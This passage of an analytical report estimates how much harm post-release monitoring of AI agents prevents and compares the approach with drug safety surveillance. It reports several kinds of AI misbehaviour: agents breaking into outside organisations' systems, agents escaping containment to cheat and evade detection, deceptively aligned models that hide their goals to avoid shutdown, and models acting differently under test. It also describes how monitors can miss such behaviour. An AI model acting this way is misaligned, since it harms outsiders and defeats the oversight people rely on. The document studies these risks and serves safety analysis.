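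Suppose 30% of agents run on their owners' machines, three providers each serve a third of the rest, and agents meet at random. Both agents in a conversation then use the same provider in 16% of cases (3 × (0.7/3)² ≈ 0.16). If the three providers pooled their records, they could examine both sides of the conversation in 49% of cases (0.7²), only one side in 42%, and neither side in 9%.

Pooling would also help against people who spread their work across providers. If a criminal sends two suspicious requests through each of three providers, and each provider investigates an account only after three flags, none of them will investigate. Together the providers would have six flags, but they would need something to link those flags, such as the same bank account number on every false invoice. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could attribute the break-in only after comparing details of this kind.

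Privacy is one obstacle. Providers could avoid exchanging prompts by turning suspicious account numbers into fingerprints and comparing only those, but simple fingerprints protect little. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit account numbers, so a computer that tries a billion per second could check them all against a fingerprint in ten seconds. Cryptographic protocols that reveal only the matches would be safer, but they still require each provider to have kept the number, and providers do not keep it for customers with zero data retention.

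Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way. A flagged session can reveal what a customer is building, possibly to a developer that sells a rival product. It also contains the model's replies, which other developers could use as training data. According to the Manhattan Institute, leading American developers do not publish even their older models partly because they fear such copying, called distillation.

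Competition law may deter the providers as well. If three of them agreed to ban a customer that was in fact innocent, that business could lose access to most of the market at once and might accuse them of a boycott. Leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. They have an interest in a broad exemption, since rivals allowed to discuss threats could also discuss prices or release dates. A narrower rule could let a neutral body compare the fingerprints and tell each provider only about its own matches, so that each decides separately what to do about its customer.

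The Manhattan Institute would grant the safe harbour on condition that the developers regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. That could make cooperation easier, but it could also move more agents to machines whose records no provider holds. The developers want the exemption partly to protect themselves against copying by Chinese companies, so Z.ai and Moonshot are unlikely to join, although their models power some of the agents in any mixed population. Owners who run agents at home could still contribute a little. After a fraud, an agent framework could offer to send the thief's account number to the neutral body, and the owner would only have to agree.

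## How much protection the measures recover

Pooled records would let providers see more of what agents do, but preventing harm also requires someone to recognise a harmful action and stop it in time. A rough calculation can combine these conditions to estimate how much harm the measures after release prevent.

For each deployment arrangement, let *h* be the share of all expected harm that arises there, and *v* the share of activity visible to someone able to act on it. Let *d* be the chance that this party detects a harmful action it can see, and *q* the share of the harm still preventable when the action is detected. The recovered share is the sum of *h* × *v* × *d* × *q* over all arrangements. Activity visible only to observers who cannot intervene does not count towards *v*, because detection without the authority to intervene may leave a hazard in place (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*,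 2026).

Suppose agents would cause €1 million of damage a year if no measures operated after release. The table divides this damage among three arrangements. All the values are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Deployment arrangement | Share of harm (*h*) | Visible (*v*) | Detected (*d*) | Still preventable (*q*) | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | €114,000 |
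| Developer's API and third-party frameworks | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 | €29,400 |
| Open-weight models on operators' hardware | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | €1,500 |
| Total | 1 | | | | €144,900 |

The measures prevent about 14% of the damage overall. The share is 28.5% in the developer's own product, 8.4% in third-party frameworks and 0.6% among local agents.

Local agents may cause a larger share of the harm as open-weight models improve, especially if criminals prefer to work unobserved. If the three harm shares were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the other values stayed the same, the measures would prevent €57,300 of damage, or about 6%.

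### The weight of each assumption

The harm shares affect the total most and have the least evidence behind them. With the other values fixed, the total ranges from 0.6%, if all harm comes from local agents, to 28.5%, if it all comes from the developer's own product. Public incident counts are not enough to determine the shares, because nobody knows how much people use each arrangement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of data for monitoring after release: how businesses integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and effects follow. There is almost no data of the first two kinds for agents that people run at home.

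The visible share has a firmer basis, since the deployment arrangement determines which text reaches the provider. But the value of 0.6 for third-party frameworks also depends on how much traffic passes through resellers or under zero-retention contracts, which outsiders can only guess. How much the provider can see of the customer also varies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, warns that customer verification differs between access channels.

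OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how well the monitors of their internal agents detect attacks in invented transcripts, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge the monitors' overall effectiveness.

The evidence on the preventable share consists of dates from a few incidents and Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. Even if irreversible calls are that rare, they could cause most of the harm. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 calls are irreversible and all calls are equally likely to go wrong. If an irreversible mistake costs €1,000 and a reversible one costs €5 to undo, the 8 irreversible calls account for 62% of the expected damage.

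The next table shows what the total would be if a single value in the first table rose to 1.

| Deployment arrangement | If all activity were visible | If all visible harm were detected | If all detected harm were preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | 15% | 22% | 26% |
| Developer's API and third-party frameworks | 16% | 20% | 19% |
| Open-weight models on operators' hardware | 16% | 15% | 15% |

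The largest single gain comes from faster response in the developer's own product, where visibility and detection are already high. For local agents, no single improvement helps much. Even if someone able to act could see everything local agents did, that person would detect only 30% of the harm and prevent a fifth of what they detected. Raising all three values for local agents to 1 would bring the total to 39%.

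Better monitoring can also change the harm shares. Suppose a developer raises detection in its own product from 0.6 to 0.8, and people responsible for a quarter of the harm there switch to running open-weight models at home. The total stays at about 14%, because the extra detection only offsets the harm that moved to models the developer can't monitor. The switch might still reduce the damage if the open-weight models were less capable.

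### Failures that happen together

Multiplying averages is accurate only if the quantities vary independently. Suppose half the damage in the developer's own product comes from wiped disks, which are easy to notice but over in seconds (*d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1), and half from slow frauds, which are hard to notice but mostly preventable once noticed (*d* = 0.3, *q* = 0.9). The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but the measures prevent 18% of the visible damage in that product instead of 30%, and the total falls from 14% to 10%.

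The error can also make the estimate too low. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in Claude Code because it was sustained, and a sustained attack also leaves more time to intervene. If slow harm were easy to detect (*d* and *q* both 0.9) and fast harm difficult (0.3 and 0.1), the same averages would give a total of 19%.

A single fault can cause many failures at once. If 1,000 assistants fail for unrelated reasons and a monitor has a 60% chance of detecting each failure, it will almost certainly detect between 550 and 650 of them. If all 1,000 have the same fault, and the monitor detects either all of the failures or none, there is a 40% chance that it detects none. The expected number of detections is 600 in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. But a bank that can refund a few wrong payments a day may not be able to refund 1,000 in one morning.

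Monitors can fail for a shared reason too. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its filing that its classifiers and monitoring systems may become outdated or be disabled by accident. While a monitor is off, *d* is zero for every agent that depends on it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes another warning, that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". A monitor built on the same family of models might then share the flaw it was supposed to detect.

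Better detection doesn't help if the harm is already complete. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that, according to the filing, agents could delete data or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its agents about five and a half hours after an alert. In the espionage campaign, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database. If the response took as long as OpenAI's, even an alert at the first stolen record would save only about a twelfth of the data in a steady six-hour theft, and none in a two-hour one.

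For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) holds that monitoring must examine an agent's actions before they have external effects. Fixed rules can block plainly forbidden actions, while another monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that do not fit the task. Depending on the severity of the risk, the response can range from extra logging to isolating the system. The invoice assistant's scaffold could hold every payment to a new account number until the owner has phoned the supplier. That would bring *q* close to 1 for false invoices, but only if whoever runs the scaffold installs the check.

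The formula leaves out protection that doesn't depend on detection, such as a bank's spending limit, which stops a large payment without anyone recognising it as fraud. If such limits halved the damage from local agents, they would prevent another €125,000 and raise the total to about 27%, without making the agents' actions any more visible.

The formula also counts only the damage prevented in the incident itself. If the developer finds and fixes the cause, the fix also prevents later incidents, which is the main benefit claimed for learning from real use.

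### The argument for learning from real use

In their February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Miles McCain, Thomas Millar and their colleagues at Anthropic argue that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works, so tests before release cannot fully describe it. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures the difficulty of a task and the second measures how long an agent runs. Still, McCain and colleagues infer that users allow agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

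The data also showed how people and the model share supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A laboratory test with no user could not have produced these findings. However, they describe common behaviour and provide little information about rare disasters.

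OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping a rapid-response process when it previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, it wrote that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow." When someone finds a new way past the safeguards, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes it and adds it to later tests. The company also cited uncertainty about how people would combine the model with other tools as a reason for its phased release. The model's safety documentation describes an "iterative deployment approach", in which OpenAI starts conservatively and makes improvements based on real use. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards initially blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI planned to reduce the inconvenience to honest users later.

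*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) supports the premise that tests before release miss problems that appear in use. It notes that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses its makers did not intend, and cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016 as an example. But evidence from use can also mislead, because an auditor could judge a model unsafe when it failed because someone used it wrongly.

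How much a developer learns, and how many harmful events occur first, depends on how the agents are deployed. Under the assumed values, someone able to act would detect 57% of harmful events in the developer's own product, so about two would occur on average by the first detection. Among local agents, the detection rate would be 3%, and about 33 events would occur by the first detection. Even then, the person who detected the event might work at a bank, for example, and have no way to tell the developer what went wrong.

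Monitoring may warn a developer before harm occurs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) observes that studies of bad outcomes arrive only after harm has accumulated, and proposes monitoring chatbots' replies for eight factors that may put users at psychological risk. Researchers would still have to follow users over time to learn which patterns predict harm.

### People outside the experiment

Critics object that learning from real use turns the public into test subjects. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) applies the term to people who buy the product. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and chairs the International AI Safety Report, called humanity a guinea pig in a large experiment and questioned the lack of independent oversight, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026).

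The objection is stronger for outsiders than for customers, who choose the product and accept its terms. The real supplier in the invoice example never chose to deal with an agent, but goes unpaid when the assistant sends the money to a thief. Bengio has warned of agents that can get past security barriers and "enter any company", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. NDTV reports that one of them gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information.

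Longer testing does not remove this problem, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Delay can also harm outsiders by keeping the best tools from people who defend computers against attack, as OpenAI argued in June. This is a good argument for giving defenders a cybersecurity model early, but it does not show that everyone should have the model. A benefit to defenders elsewhere also does not compensate a company that an agent breaks into.

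Irreversible harm is a harder problem, because lessons learned afterward can only prevent later harm. A fix made after one owner's disk is wiped can protect the next owner, but one made after an attack that destroyed a country's banking records might come too late to matter. Developers also cannot count on detection improving as fast as the danger grows. In an interview reported in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

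Supporters can reply that developers should raise the stakes gradually, so that the first mistakes do little harm. Anthropic's vending machine is an example. Gardhouse and colleagues call its financial losses trivial, and the trial showed that the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then improved the models and the oversight tools and added a second agent as "CEO", but the new version still failed at the Wall Street Journal. The lessons did not fully transfer to another office, and there is even less reason to expect them to transfer to a bank. Gradual steps also become harder to arrange when a new model is much more capable than the last, or when anyone can download it and choose the stakes themselves.

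### A model that waits for an opportunity

Raising the stakes gradually works only if a dangerous model shows some sign of danger while the stakes are low. *Deceptive Alignment* describes a model that would show none. Its goal differs from the one its developers intended, and it behaves well so that they won't shut it down or decline to deploy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn", and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described how such models could cause a catastrophe.

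Ordinary use provides almost no evidence against the possibility that a model is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a fault that causes harm in 1 of 100,000 sessions. If the developer would notice every failure and sees none in a million sessions, the probability of the fault falls below 1 in 2 million. But if the 1% chance is instead that the model is waiting for an opportunity that has not yet come, the probability remains 1%, because a waiting model and a trustworthy one would both produce a million clean sessions. Anthropic counts Claude's habit of stopping to ask questions as a form of oversight, but a deceptive model would not ask a question that might interfere with its plan.

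One reply is that tests before release have the same weakness. According to Transformer, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that testing is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them. A model can behave differently under test without having a hidden goal. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, imagines a model that keeps learning after release and becomes more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a formal test. Monitoring the model in real use would reveal the difference.

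Another reply is that agents have so far misbehaved early and for small rewards. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. OpenAI could study the Hugging Face agents and train a later model not to repeat their behaviour. This suggests that warnings can come before a catastrophe, but the evidence comes only from agents that were caught. A model that waited for a larger reward would leave no such record, and researchers disagree about whether training is likely to produce such a model. Until they know, a clean record in tests or use is a weak reason to give a model more power. A spending limit enforced by the bank is safer because it does not depend on the model's intentions.

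### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators face a similar problem and require both testing and monitoring. A company must normally test a new drug in clinical trials before selling it, and a plan to monitor the drug afterwards does not excuse the company from the trials. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and regulators can respond by requiring a warning or withdrawing the drug. These reports are necessary because, by the rule of three, a side effect that never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients could still affect as many as 1 in 1,000.

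The assumed values show why the same arrangement makes sense for agents. Suppose tests before release prevented half of the €1 million in damage. Tests alone would leave €500,000, and the measures after release alone would leave about €855,000. If those measures also prevented 14% of the damage the tests missed, using both would leave about €428,000.

Reporting should work better for drugs than for agents. Every box of a drug contains the same substance, whereas an agent changes with its memory and scaffold. A manufacturer knows roughly how many boxes it has sold, but nobody counts the sessions of agents that people run at home. The main risk of a drug also falls on the patient who agreed to take it. One advantage of hosted agents is that a provider can watch them continuously and correct a fault for every customer at once.

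Medical AI is a closer comparison, because the products are software and the hospitals that use them are separate from the developers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track technical changes in a system while hospitals check the safety of clinical work, and that both use the findings to improve the next version. It warns that this may be difficult because each organisation keeps its own data. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They say that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and propose statistical tests to distinguish a change in the patients' data from a decline in the tool's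 performance.
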